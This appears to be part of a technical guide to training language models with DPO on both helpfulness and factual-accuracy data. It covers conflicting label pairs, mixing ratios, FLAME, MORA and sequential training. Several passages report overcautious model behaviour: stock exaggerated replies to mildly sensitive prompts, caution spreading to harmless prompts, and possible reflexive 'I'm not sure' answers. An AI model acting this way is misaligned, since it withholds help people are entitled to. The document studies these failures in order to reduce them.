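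The team also tried leaving out the 10,000 pairs in which both answers were false. They conclude that keeping these pairs works better, since Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate was 0.8% with them and 2.4% without. Of the five models tested, however, three had lower hallucination rates with the pairs, but four had higher average factuality scores without them. A developer who doubts the value of ranking one false answer above another loses little by dropping these pairs.

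#### When accuracy should not always win

The first step of F-DPO reflects a value judgement. If one answer has a flag of 1 and the other has a flag of 0, the method prefers the accurate one, however small the error and however large the difference in helpfulness. That is right for a question about the capital of Australia. It is harder to defend when a detailed guide to repairing a bicycle loses to two correct but useless sentences because the guide gives the wrong year for the bicycle's invention.

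In fiction, the rule can penalize what the user asked for. Suppose a user wants a story about a detective on the Moon. The better answer is a story full of invented people and events, and the other is a dry paragraph about lunar geology. A judge told to flag fabricated details could flag the story and pass the geology, and F-DPO would then train the model to prefer the geology. Similarly, if someone asks whether Sydney is a nicer place to live than Canberra, the judge could flag a thoughtful argument because it contains claims that nobody can verify, and pass "Sydney has more people", which is easy to verify but doesn't answer the question. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend their method for factual and safety-critical tasks and advise against it for creative ones.

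Unreliable flags add to the damage on such prompts. In the invented audit, only 720 of the 1,260 conflicts that the error-prone judge found were real. Dropping all 1,260 pairs would discard 540 good ones. Swapping their labels would make 720 correct and 540 wrong. At the start of training these would largely cancel, leaving a net effect of only about 180 correct pairs. The penalty would also give the wrong labels extra weight.

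The error rate varies widely by subject. In medicine and law, 88% of the apparent conflicts would be real, compared with 47% in mathematics and code and 18% in creative writing and chat. With this judge, swapping labels makes sense for medical and legal pairs but would do more harm than good for creative ones.

Some training software can allow for a known share of wrong labels. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, lists a "robust" loss for this purpose. If ε is the chance that a label is the wrong way round and $\ell(m)$ is the ordinary DPO loss, the robust version is

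$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss with correct labels. But the correction becomes unstable as ε approaches one half. It makes the first gradient steps about 11% larger at ε = 0.05 and seven times larger at the example's 43% error rate, including the steps on mislabelled pairs. It also assumes the same error rate for all pairs. For creative writing, the true rate would be 82%, which is outside the range the software accepts. Improving the flags or leaving those pairs alone would be a better use of time.

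### Replacing the answers

Dropping or relabelling a pair doesn't improve its answers, and often neither answer is what anyone would want. "Canberra" is correct but curt, and the Sydney sentence is friendly but false. A better answer might be "The capital is Canberra. Sydney is larger and better known, so people often assume it's the capital." This is more helpful than the first and more accurate than the second. Pairing it with each of them gives two pairs on which the helpfulness and accuracy labels agree.

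#### SIPO

Li and colleagues developed a method called SIPO that has the model write such answers itself. It works as follows:

1. **Train a model for each objective.** Each one learns from ordinary DPO with that objective's labels.
2. **Sample.** For each conflicting pair, the models write new answers together. At every token, the software combines their predictions using a weight between 0 and 1. Six different weights give six answers.
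3. **Revise.** One of the models reviews each answer and suggests three improvements. The combination of models that wrote the answer then rewrites it.
4. **Filter.** The software scores the revised and unrevised answers with the DPO-trained models and with weighted averages of them. A new answer passes only if it beats both original answers on every score. If several pass, the one with the highest average wins.
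5. **Train again.** Each model trains on two pairs, with the new answer chosen over each original. An extra loss term rewards the model for reproducing the new answer.

Each prompt therefore needs six answers, six reviews and six rewrites, or 45,000 generated texts for the 2,500 conflicting pairs from BeaverTails. The filter found a suitable answer for 2,102 of these pairs (84%). For HelpSteer, where the objectives were correctness and verbosity, it found one for 369 of 582 (63%). The remaining pairs still conflict, so the developer has to drop or relabel them.

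Implementing the filter from the published formula could be a mistake, because the formula leaves out the reference model and scores an answer by its log-probability alone, which would favour short, predictable text. The new HelpSteer answers were more verbose than the originals, so this may be an error in the paper but not in the code.

SIPO gave a better Pareto front than the other methods on both datasets. However, the combined decoding from step 2, applied to the original models with no further training, also beat every DPO-based method the team tried. SIPO used the same decoding in the final evaluation, so only its lead over decoding alone can be credited to the new answers. That lead was larger on BeaverTails, where conflict is more common.

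Revising and filtering both improved the results. Li and colleagues found that replacing the filter with a random choice of revised answers lowered the front more than leaving out the revision did. On HelpSteer, the unfiltered version was sometimes worse than combined decoding with no further training. A second round of training on the original conflicting labels gave the worst results.

When the team ran SIPO on pairs without a conflict, the front did not improve, and at some weights it was worse than with combined decoding alone. This is evidence that the gains on conflicting pairs didn't come merely from extra training on self-written answers. SIPO may also have failed here because one original answer in such a pair is already better on both objectives, which makes it harder for the model to beat.

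#### Are the new answers better on both objectives?

Li and colleagues scored the new answers with reward models they had not used for the filtering. On HelpSteer, the new answers beat the best originals by 6% on correctness and 27% on verbosity. On BeaverTails, they scored much higher on harmlessness, but their average helpfulness reward was 0.4 (about 12%) lower than that of the originals labelled more helpful.

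At least some of the BeaverTails answers therefore failed the test that defines the method. The filter passed them because it relied on scores from the models being trained, and those scores don't always match an outside judge's. Training still improved the final model's helpfulness, which is hard to explain if the new pairs taught it to prefer less helpful answers. Perhaps the benefit of removing the contradiction outweighed the harm from the faulty labels, but the experiments don't settle this.

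The HelpSteer result should also be read cautiously if the aim is factual accuracy. The 6% gain in correctness comes from a reward model rather than a fact-check. The revision instructions call for answers that are "more correct and verbose", and their worked example suggests adding specific examples and historical background. Each added detail is another claim that could be wrong. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia also can't correct the mistake by reviewing its own work.

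Li and colleagues suggest using a stronger model to write the new answers, though they haven't tested this. For factual questions, it seems at least as important to give the writer a reliable reference and then check each new answer against it. This costs more, but the developer needs to do it only for conflicting pairs.

#### Reward Consistency Sampling

Xu and colleagues' Reward Consistency Sampling is a less demanding way to replace conflicting pairs. It generates eight new answers to each prompt and adds the two originals. It scores all ten on every objective and selects the pairs in which one answer is better than the other on every objective. From these, it keeps the pair with the largest gap on the objective the developer is currently training.

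SIPO needs a new answer that beats both originals, whereas this method only needs two answers out of ten that all the objectives rank in the same order. With two objectives, the search fails only if their rankings of the ten answers are exact opposites, which would happen about once in 3.6 million prompts if the rankings were unrelated. Xu and colleagues had no failures with two objectives and 30 with three. The method therefore removes conflicts without shrinking the dataset.

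A consistent pair may still contain two poor answers. The chosen answer might also be only slightly better on one objective, so a small scoring error could make the pair conflict again. For accuracy, a developer could require the chosen answer to pass a factuality check as well as win the comparison.

The main experiment continued from the same harmless model as the filtering test. It compared the new pairs with the original helpfulness pairs, with a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and with a simpler selection that chose the answer with the highest average reward and rejected the one with the lowest:

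| Training data | UltraFeedback: harmless | UltraFeedback: helpful | HelpSteer2: harmless | HelpSteer2: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 60.2% |
| Mixture | 76.5% | 63.7% | 83.3% | 52.1% |
| Highest against lowest average | 74.6% | 66.9% | 80.8% | 55.4% |
| Reward Consistency Sampling | 84.4% | 71.1% | 84.2% | 62.9% |

The paper's headline claim is an average improvement of 13.37% in the harmless rate and the helpful win rate. The gain is actually in percentage points: on UltraFeedback, the average of the two scores was 64.41 with the original pairs and 77.78 with the new ones. All of the gain came from harmlessness, which rose by 27.9 points, while helpfulness fell by 1.2. On HelpSteer2 both scores rose, but the average gain was smaller, at 7.8 points.

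The original pairs are also an easy baseline to beat, because they don't reflect harmlessness at all. The average gain over the best alternative in the table was 7.1 points on UltraFeedback and 5.4 on HelpSteer2. With MODPO instead of DPO, the advantage over a simple mixture on UltraFeedback shrank to 1 point.

The comparison with filtering is more impressive. On UltraFeedback, keeping only the pairs on which the two objectives agreed gave 91.0% for harmlessness and 43.4% for helpfulness. Reward Consistency Sampling scored 6.5 points lower on harmlessness but 27.8 points higher on helpfulness.

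An ablation on HelpSteer2 separates the contribution of each step. When the team picked the pair with the largest helpfulness gap among the ten answers and ignored harmlessness, helpfulness reached 69.6%, compared with 60.2% for the original pairs, so the fresh answers alone made training on helpfulness more effective. Harmlessness, however, was only 70.0%. Picking a consistent pair at random gave 86.7% for harmlessness but only 55.0% for helpfulness. The full method falls between these two on both scores.

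Xu and colleagues also prove that, in the multi-objective methods they study, a second objective opposes the first on a given pair if and only if the pair is inconsistent. The proof applies to one pair at a time, so it doesn't cover conflicts between different pairs, such as the two about blood-pressure drugs.

In a further experiment, the team trained a model for harmlessness and then helpfulness on the original pairs, followed by truthfulness data from UltraFeedback. With the original truthfulness pairs, the model scored 67.0% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and had a helpful win rate of 70.9%. With the new pairs, it scored 68.1% and 76.1%. The gain in truthfulness is too small to mean much, but helpfulness rose by about 5 points with no apparent loss of accuracy. By contrast, mixing in pairs for the earlier objectives raised helpfulness by less than 2 points and lowered the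 TruthfulQA score to 63.7%.

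## Setting mixing ratios and applying accuracy pairs by type of prompt

After repairing or removing the conflicting pairs, a developer usually still has two sets of data, one labelled for helpfulness and the other for accuracy, and has to decide how to combine them. People often talk about this as a single mixing ratio, but there are three separate controls:

- The sampling share is the proportion of accuracy pairs among all the pairs the model sees in training.
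- The loss weight is how much an accuracy pair counts compared with a helpfulness pair.
- The choice of prompts determines which kinds of question have accuracy pairs at all.

Two runs with the same sampling share and loss weight could produce very different models if one uses accuracy pairs from pub trivia and the other uses pairs from medical questions.

### When sampling and weighting do the same thing

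Take an invented dataset of 12,000 helpfulness pairs and 3,000 accuracy pairs. Random draws from the pool give a sampling share of 20%. To give both sets equal influence, the developer can draw accuracy pairs half of the time, or keep the random draws and give each accuracy pair four times the weight of a helpfulness pair. In general, if a set makes up a share $s$ of the pool and should have a share $p$ of the influence, its loss weight is

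$$w = \frac{p}{s}$$

which gives 2.5 for the accuracy pairs and 0.625 for the helpfulness pairs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, prove that the two methods have the same gradient when every training step uses the whole dataset.

In practice, each training step uses a small batch, and weighting makes the steps noisier than sampling does. A random batch of 64 contains 12.8 accuracy pairs on average, give or take 3.2, so their influence varies by about 25% from batch to batch. With equal sampling, a batch contains 32, give or take 4, and their influence varies half as much. Li, Xu and colleagues measured the effect in translation models trained on 56 million Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 Romanian ones. The variance in gradient size was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with sampling. Training was faster with sampling, but both methods eventually reached the same loss.

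The drawback of sampling is that it repeats data. If the hypothetical run makes 12,000 draws, equal sampling shows the model each accuracy pair twice and leaves out about half of the helpfulness pairs. In the translation experiments, heavy oversampling made a model overfit the Romanian data before it had finished learning French. Both problems should be milder in a DPO run, which is much shorter and usually has a smaller imbalance.

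A loss weight also can't make up for pairs that the model never sees. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) combined 10,000 safety pairs with ten copies of a set of 250 coding pairs, treating each copy as a separate task. When they sampled all eleven tasks equally, the model saw only about 1,136 safety pairs in one epoch, and its non-toxic rate peaked at 90% even with adjustable loss weights. When they adjusted the sampling instead, the rate soon came close to 100%.

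#### Pairs of unequal strength and length

Sampling accuracy and helpfulness pairs equally doesn't guarantee that they influence the model equally. DPO gives less weight to pairs the model has already learned, and one kind may be easier to learn. Suppose that partway through training with β = 0.1, the accuracy pairs have a margin of 20 and the helpfulness pairs a margin of 5. Their gradient weights are then 0.12 and 0.38. If the gradients are otherwise the same size, the accuracy pairs have only 24% of the influence.

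Loss weights drift in the same way, and they also interact with the cap that most training software puts on the size of each step. If a batch contains several accuracy pairs with large gradients, a high weight may push the step over the cap, and the software then shrinks the whole step, including the part from helpfulness.

DPO adds up log-probabilities over every token, so a pair of long answers often has a larger gradient, and it also takes up more of the batch. Suppose helpfulness answers average 400 tokens and accuracy answers 50. A mixture with equal numbers of pairs is then 89% helpfulness by token count. If the software fills each batch to a fixed 28,800 tokens, the batch holds 64 pairs at equal shares but only about 44 when a fifth are accuracy pairs. Changing the sampling share therefore changes the number of pairs per step, while changing the loss weight doesn't. A developer should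 report the ratio in pairs and log the average gradient size for each kind of pair.

### What a ratio can and can't settle

No sampling share or loss weight can satisfy both labels on a conflicting pair. The margin settles at a single value, which can favour Canberra or Sydney, but not both, depending on how much weight each label gets.

A ratio can work when the two kinds of pair cover different prompts, because the model can use the prompt to tell which behaviour to learn. Suppose 80% of the helpfulness pairs favour the more detailed answer and 80% of the accuracy pairs favour the briefer one. The helpfulness prompts are all chat and the accuracy prompts are all factual questions. The table gives the reward for detail that a DPO run would settle at, depending on whether the model learns one preference for everything or a separate one for each type of prompt:

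| Sampling share of accuracy pairs | One preference for all prompts | Separate preference: chat | Separate preference: factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| 80% | −0.75 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

A model that learns a single preference for all prompts can fit one set of labels better only by fitting the other worse. If it instead learns a separate preference for each type of prompt, the sampling share affects only how quickly it learns each one. Real models are presumably in between, since they use the same weights for both types of prompt.

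In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, while models trained on mixtures learned both. Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. When they raised the loss weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

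Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward models may in effect classify the prompt first and then score the answer accordingly, and that larger models do this better. Their work predates DPO, and they asked people to choose the more "helpful and honest" answer, so it is weak evidence for the right share of accuracy data today. But the explanation probably applies to accuracy too, provided the prompts differ.

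### Choosing a ratio

Neither pooling all the data nor sampling each set equally is a reliable default. Corrado and colleagues compared the two in DPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model. On a mixture of UltraFeedback and safety data, the pooled run won only 6.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, about the same as a model trained on safety data alone. Equal sampling raised this to 15.5% and barely affected safety. On a mixture of chat, coding and safety data, equal sampling did worse, solving 37.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 54.9% for the pooled run.

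A mixture may also score outside the range of the two single-objective runs, which is a good reason to measure mixtures instead of estimating them. In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained a model with DPO on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. It gave harmless answers to 39.7% of prompts designed to provoke harmful ones, compared with 96.9% for a model trained on safety alone and 62.9% for one trained on helpfulness alone. The comparison isn't exact, because the helpfulness-only model was the published Zephyr-7B-β, which had a different training set-up.

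A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the starting model, β, the learning rate and the total number of draws, so that only the ratio varies.
2. Train one model on helpfulness pairs alone and another on accuracy pairs alone.
3. Train three or four mixtures.
4. Test every model on both objectives and plot the scores against each other.
5. Rule out any model below a minimum accuracy level chosen in advance, and take the most helpful of the rest.

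Here are invented results for the dataset of 12,000 helpfulness pairs and 3,000 accuracy pairs, with 12,000 draws per run. Helpfulness is the win rate against the starting model, and accuracy is the share of 1,000 factual questions that the model answers correctly. The starting model scores 76% on accuracy.

| Sampling share of accuracy pairs | Times each accuracy pair appears | Helpfulness | Accuracy |
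|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 66% | 71% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 66% | 75% |
| 25% | 1 | 65% | 80% |
| 50% | 2 | 62% | 83% |
| 75% | 3 | 57% | 84% |
| 100% | 4 | 48% | 84% |

In the invented table, training on helpfulness alone lowers accuracy by five points, and training on accuracy alone raises it by eight. The drop is realistic. When Chaduvula and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with ordinary DPO, its hallucination rate on AlpacaEval rose from 11% to 15%. Neither single-objective run in the table is on the Pareto front, because the 10% mixture is as helpful as the helpfulness-only run and more accurate, and the 75% mixture is as accurate as the accuracy-only run and more helpful.

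Suppose the minimum accuracy is 80%. The 25% mixture barely reaches it, and with 1,000 questions the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the model could easily fall short on a new test. The developer tries a 35% mixture and gets 64% for helpfulness and 82% for accuracy. Losing one point of helpfulness seems reasonable for the extra safety margin. The developer should then repeat the chosen run with a different random seed and test it on new questions, since the best of several runs tends to look better than it is.

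The minimum should also apply to each important type of prompt. If the model trained on the 35% mixture gets only 74% of the medical questions right, raising the overall share of accuracy pairs to 50% would probably help a little, but it would also add pairs about geography and football. Collecting more medical pairs would work better.

Developers of current models also choose their mixtures by experiment. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, began with 100,000 pairs drawn almost evenly from its prompts. It then tested leaving out each subject and, separately, combining 50,000 pairs from the original mixture with 50,000 from a single subject. The final, hand-made mixture beat random sampling. More data did not always improve the results, so the paper treated the amount of data as a separate setting. Adding prompts from one subject didn't reliably raise scores in that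 subject either, because the benefit depended on how the two answers in each pair differed. A developer who adds accuracy pairs should therefore check that accuracy goes up.

The best mixture for one use may not be the best for another. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) built a DPO dataset that was 30% smaller than Tulu 3's and gave better results across 14 benchmarks, but found that the ideal composition depended on the task.

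#### Letting the software adjust the ratio

Corrado and colleagues' AutoMixAlign changes the ratio during training. It first trains a specialist model on each dataset and records the specialist's loss on every pair. It then trains the final model, giving more influence to the dataset on which that model's loss is furthest above the specialist's. This takes about as much compute as two ordinary DPO runs, less than a grid of six runs.

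On the mixture of chat, coding and safety data, the method averaged 54.4, compared with 51.0 for pooling and 45.0 for equal sampling. On UltraFeedback and safety data, the method scored 53.8 and equal sampling 53.2, so a simple ratio did almost as well.

The method assumes that one model can match every specialist, which is impossible on conflicting pairs. An accuracy specialist and a helpfulness specialist might each reach a loss of 0.1 on their own label, but a single model can't get the average of the two losses below 0.693. The method would then balance the two shortfalls regardless of how much accuracy the developer needs. Developers should therefore audit and repair conflicting pairs before using it, and the final model still has to meet the minimum accuracy level.

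### FLAME: accuracy pairs for factual questions only

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was an early method that limited accuracy pairs to prompts that call for facts. Built on Llama-2 70B, it asks the model whether answering each prompt would require factual knowledge from Wikipedia. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" counts as factual, but "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon" doesn't. The model classified 1,013 of the 3,200 fine-tuning prompts as factual.

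For the DPO stage, the team had the model write four answers to each of about 20,000 new prompts. The same model scored the answers for helpfulness, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers made a helpfulness pair. For factual prompts only, a checker used retrieved Wikipedia passages to check each claim and calculate the share of correct claims in each answer. The answers with the highest and lowest shares made an accuracy pair, but the team discarded the pair if the two helpfulness scores differed by more than 0.5 on the five-point scale.

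That filter matters as much as the choice of prompts. Factual prompts kept their helpfulness pairs, so the helpfulness and accuracy labels could still favour different answers on those prompts. But they could directly contradict each other only when the two answers were almost equally helpful.

The team measured helpfulness by the win rate against a model trained on helpfulness pairs alone, and accuracy by the claims in 183 biographies:

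| Training | Win rate | Correct claims | Correct and false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 and 26.8 |
| Helpfulness pairs only | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 and 35.0 |
| Accuracy pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 and 23.9 |
| Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 and 30.3 |
| Both, after changes to fine-tuning | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 and 28.5 |

Training on both kinds of pair made the model as helpful as training on helpfulness pairs alone, and put its accuracy about halfway between the two single-objective runs. The rest of FLAME's improvement came from the earlier fine-tuning stage, where the team replaced human answers to factual prompts with the model's own.

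Answer lengths suggest that the model trained on both kinds of pair learned to treat factual prompts differently. Its AlpacaEval answers were as long as the helpfulness-only model's, but its biographies were 7% shorter. They contained 13% fewer false claims and only 4% fewer correct ones.

#### Did limiting the prompts help?

When Lin and colleagues made accuracy pairs from every prompt instead, the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%, while the share of correct claims rose from 45.0% to 46.8%. Limiting the prompts therefore seems to have protected helpfulness while slightly lowering accuracy. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

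Restricting the check further, to only the sentences that the model judged factual, lowered the share of correct claims to 42.9%, which the team attributes to mistakes by the sentence classifier. The claim checker also agreed only weakly with human annotations (rank correlation 0.34), so better labels might have produced a larger gain.

FLAME's sampling ratio is less clear than its choice of prompts. The run that used both kinds of pair drew "uniformly" from 18,454 helpfulness pairs and 3,315 accuracy pairs for 500 steps, with a batch size of 64. If that means equal shares of each kind, as seems more likely, the model saw each accuracy pair nearly five times. If it means random draws from the whole pool, accuracy pairs made up only 15% of the training. Assuming equal shares, the repetition seems to have done little harm. Results were almost the same in another run with 5,126 accuracy pairs,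 where each would have appeared about three times.

#### The source of the accurate answers

A pilot study by the same team found that training a model to prefer answers written with a reference can make it less accurate. For biographies, the team trained the smaller Llama-2 7B to prefer answers written with the help of retrieved documents over its own unaided ones. The share of correct claims fell from 39.1% for the original model to 23.5%, even though the chosen answers were more accurate than the rejected ones. When both answers came from the model itself and a fact-checker chose the better one, the share rose to 41.6%.

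This is probably because the model can't learn hundreds of new facts from a few examples, but it can learn to sound like a writer who has looked them up. Checking the model's answers against a reference is therefore safer than training it on facts it hasn't learned.

#### Experiments since FLAME

Nobody seems to have varied the share of accuracy pairs in small steps while keeping the rest of a DPO run fixed. FLAME compares only three settings: no accuracy pairs, a mixture, and accuracy pairs alone. Follow-up papers mostly vary something else.

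FactAlign, another method for long factual answers, mixes its factuality data with general preference data. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a study that tries to reproduce such methods, cites FactAlign's own test of leaving out the general data. The factuality score barely changed, from 61.74 to 61.33. The general data apparently didn't dilute the factual training, but the score doesn't measure how that data affected helpfulness.

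*Stick to What You Know* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of a ratio, although it uses supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. It varied the share of claims in the training answers that the model already knew, and kept the prompts, the number of refusals and all other settings the same. A higher share led to fewer hallucinations but less informative answers. This suggests that accuracy pairs would cause a similar trade-off if the chosen answers are more accurate because they leave things out.

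Other recent work uses reinforcement learning, where the balance depends on rewards instead of pairs. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that rewarding only accuracy and detail can produce answers that are true but irrelevant. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for length. Developers using DPO can guard against the same problem by testing whether accurate answers still address the question.

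### Shortcuts from single-purpose datasets

Training each objective only on its own prompts prevents direct contradictions, but it can teach the model shortcuts. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. A stock reply scored well on the harmlessness prompts, which never required a useful one. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

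Huang, Lin and colleagues argued in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (May 2026) that the prompts themselves cause this. They had a model answer safety prompts 16, 32 or 64 times each, and more than 30% of the answers got the lowest helpfulness score. Generating more answers didn't help. Some of this is unavoidable, since a request for help with a crime has no answer that is both safe and helpful in the ordinary sense.

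The stronger evidence comes from training on these answers together with helpfulness data. The model gave harmless responses more than 99% of the time, but its caution spread to prompts that didn't need it. Its helpfulness win rate was only 53% to 54%, compared with 68% for a model trained on helpfulness alone.

#### Rewriting the prompts

The proposed remedy, MORA, creates prompts that require both safety and helpfulness. It finds safety prompts with mostly unhelpful answers and has a language model combine each with an ordinary request in several ways. The model in training answers each new version many times, and MORA keeps the versions that produce both safe and unsafe answers. For each version, the most helpful safe answer becomes the chosen answer, and the least helpful unsafe answer becomes the rejected one. MORA then picks the version of each prompt with the largest helpfulness gap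 between these two answers.

Huang and colleagues replaced their safety data with 5,856 such pairs and mixed them with UltraFeedback:

| Training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on the mixture | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Better answers to the original prompts (RSDPO-W) | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

The middle row is the most useful comparison because its method also selects from newly generated answers. Better answers account for nearly all of the gain in harmlessness, while the gain in helpfulness seems to come from the new prompts. The two methods select answers differently, though, so the prompts may not account for all of the gain in helpfulness.

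#### Would the remedy work for accuracy?

The same shortcut could easily appear in accuracy training, where the model could learn to give a terse reply or say "I'm not sure" whenever a question looks factual. A combined prompt might be "My daughter has a quiz tomorrow. Can you write her a cheerful paragraph about Australia's capital and how it was chosen?" A response would fail if it accurately named the capital and said nothing else, or if it were a cheerful paragraph that called Sydney the capital.

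Huang and colleagues did not test this, because they rewrote only the safety data. They did train some models on helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in turn. In three of four set-ups, MORA scored 3 to 6 points higher than ordinary DPO on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and in the fourth the scores were the same. The rewritten safety pairs may have interfered less with what the model learned from the truthfulness data, which could raise the score without any improvement in the accuracy pairs.

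The method will probably work less well for accuracy than for safety, for two reasons. First, any model can produce a safe answer by refusing, but it can produce a correct one only if it has learned the fact. If it has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, all of its confident answers will fail the check, and the software will discard the prompt unless "I don't know" counts as a pass. Second, fact-checkers miss some errors, and choosing the most helpful answer that passes favours detailed answers that contain them.

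The choice of rejected answer would also need to change. MORA rejects an answer that is both unsafe and unhelpful. The equivalent for accuracy would be an answer that is both false and unhelpful, but a model could learn to avoid such answers because they are unhelpful, without learning anything about factual accuracy. FLAME's rule of pairing answers with similar helpfulness scores is better suited to accuracy because it leaves factual correctness as the main difference between the two answers.

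## Training the objectives in separate runs

A developer can train on helpfulness pairs and accuracy pairs in separate DPO runs instead of mixing them in one, so that no run contains opposite labels, and then combine the results. Sequential DPO trains the second objective on top of the first. Merging trains two models from the same starting point and averages their weights, as in DPO soups. Multi-objective decoding keeps both models and combines their next-token predictions during generation.

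If each pair appears once, two separate runs take about as many training steps as one pooled run. The costs differ more afterwards:

| Procedure | Training | To change the balance | To generate each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | Two runs, one after the other | Train again | Run one model |
| Merging | Two runs, side by side if hardware allows | Average the weights again | Run one model |
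| Multi-objective decoding | Two runs, side by side if hardware allows | Change one number | Run two models |

### Training one objective after the other

In sequential DPO, the model from the first stage becomes both the starting model and the reference model for the second. The exact solution behind DPO multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. Doing this twice with the same β gives

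$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r_2(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y))/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two objectives. In theory, the second stage adds its reward to the first, the model forgets nothing, and the order makes no difference. Suppose helpfulness training alone would move the margin on the Canberra pair by 4 towards Sydney, and accuracy training alone would move it by 10 towards Canberra. Either order ends with a margin of 6 in Canberra's favour.

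Real runs fall short of this because the training pairs cover only a tiny fraction of what users ask. The DPO loss is computed only on the pairs in the current dataset, so if the second stage contains only factual questions, no term in the loss helps preserve what the model learned about chat.

#### Results on four datasets

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, the most systematic test of this, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives from each of four datasets, in both orders. It used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small add-on matrices called adapters, here with about 1% as many weights as the model. Each stage lasted one epoch with β = 0.3.

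The table follows the objective that came first in each run. The paper multiplies its margins by β, so 0.3 in the table equals a margin of 1 as defined earlier. The last two columns give the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin. A share of 50% means no net change from the original model.

| Dataset | Order | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 | Positive after stage 1 | Positive after stage 2 |
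|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.731 | 0.228 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.925 | 0.707 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.622 | 1.230 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.071 | 16.930 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
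| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 8.195 | 15.114 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 5.331 | 13.114 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Harmlessness training removed more than two thirds of the helpful margin in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. In UltraFeedback, instruction-following and honesty reinforced each other whichever was trained first. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the mean helpful margin doubled while the share of pairs with a positive margin fell by ten percentage points. Large gains on a minority of pairs must have hidden the losses in the average.

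"Forgetting" may be the wrong word for the fall in the helpful margin in HH-RLHF. Harmlessness training lowered the margin by 0.508 when the team applied it to the original model and by 0.503 when they applied it after helpfulness training. It seems to have had the same side effect whether or not the model had first been trained for helpfulness. Adding the effects of the two separate stages gives a predicted final margin of 0.223, close to the measured 0.228.

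The same sum comes within 30% of the measured margin in all eight runs. A developer who has trained a separate model on each objective, and tested both models on both objectives, can therefore roughly predict the result of training one model on the two objectives in sequence.

In the helpful-then-harmless run on HH-RLHF, the losses were largest on the quarter of helpful pairs that the model had ranked most confidently. The least confident quarter barely changed, so a spot check of borderline pairs would have missed the damage.

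None of the eight runs had a factual-accuracy objective, and the paper leaves factuality to future work. The closest objective was UltraFeedback's honesty ratings, which are about expressing the right level of confidence. The study also provides little evidence about conflicting pairs, because the two HH-RLHF sets shared under 1% of their prompts and contained no pairs with reversed labels. Each run used a single random seed, and the team scored fixed answers instead of having the models write new ones.

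#### What the gradient cosines show

The obvious explanation for forgetting is that each step towards the second objective is a step away from the first. The cosine of the angle $\varphi$ between the two gradients tests this. If $g_1$ is the gradient of the first objective's loss, a small step of length $s$ down the second objective's gradient changes the first loss by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_1 \approx -s\,\lVert g_1 \rVert \cos\varphi$$

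A cosine of −1 means that the step harms the first objective as much as a step of that length can. At 0 it does no harm, and at +1 it helps as much as possible.

The average cosines in the eight runs ranged from −0.007 to +0.028. The HH-RLHF run that lost most of its helpful margin had the lowest average, which corresponds to 0.7% of the harm that direct opposition would cause. This is evidence against direct opposition as the cause, and the paper favours indirect causes, such as gradual drift or a difference in the strength of the two training signals.

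The evidence is weaker than it appears, because the same diagnostic also failed to detect when training on one objective strongly helped the other. Honesty training raised the instruction-following margin by 6.9, so those gradients should have pointed in similar directions. Their measured cosine was only +0.004, and −0.001 in the other order.

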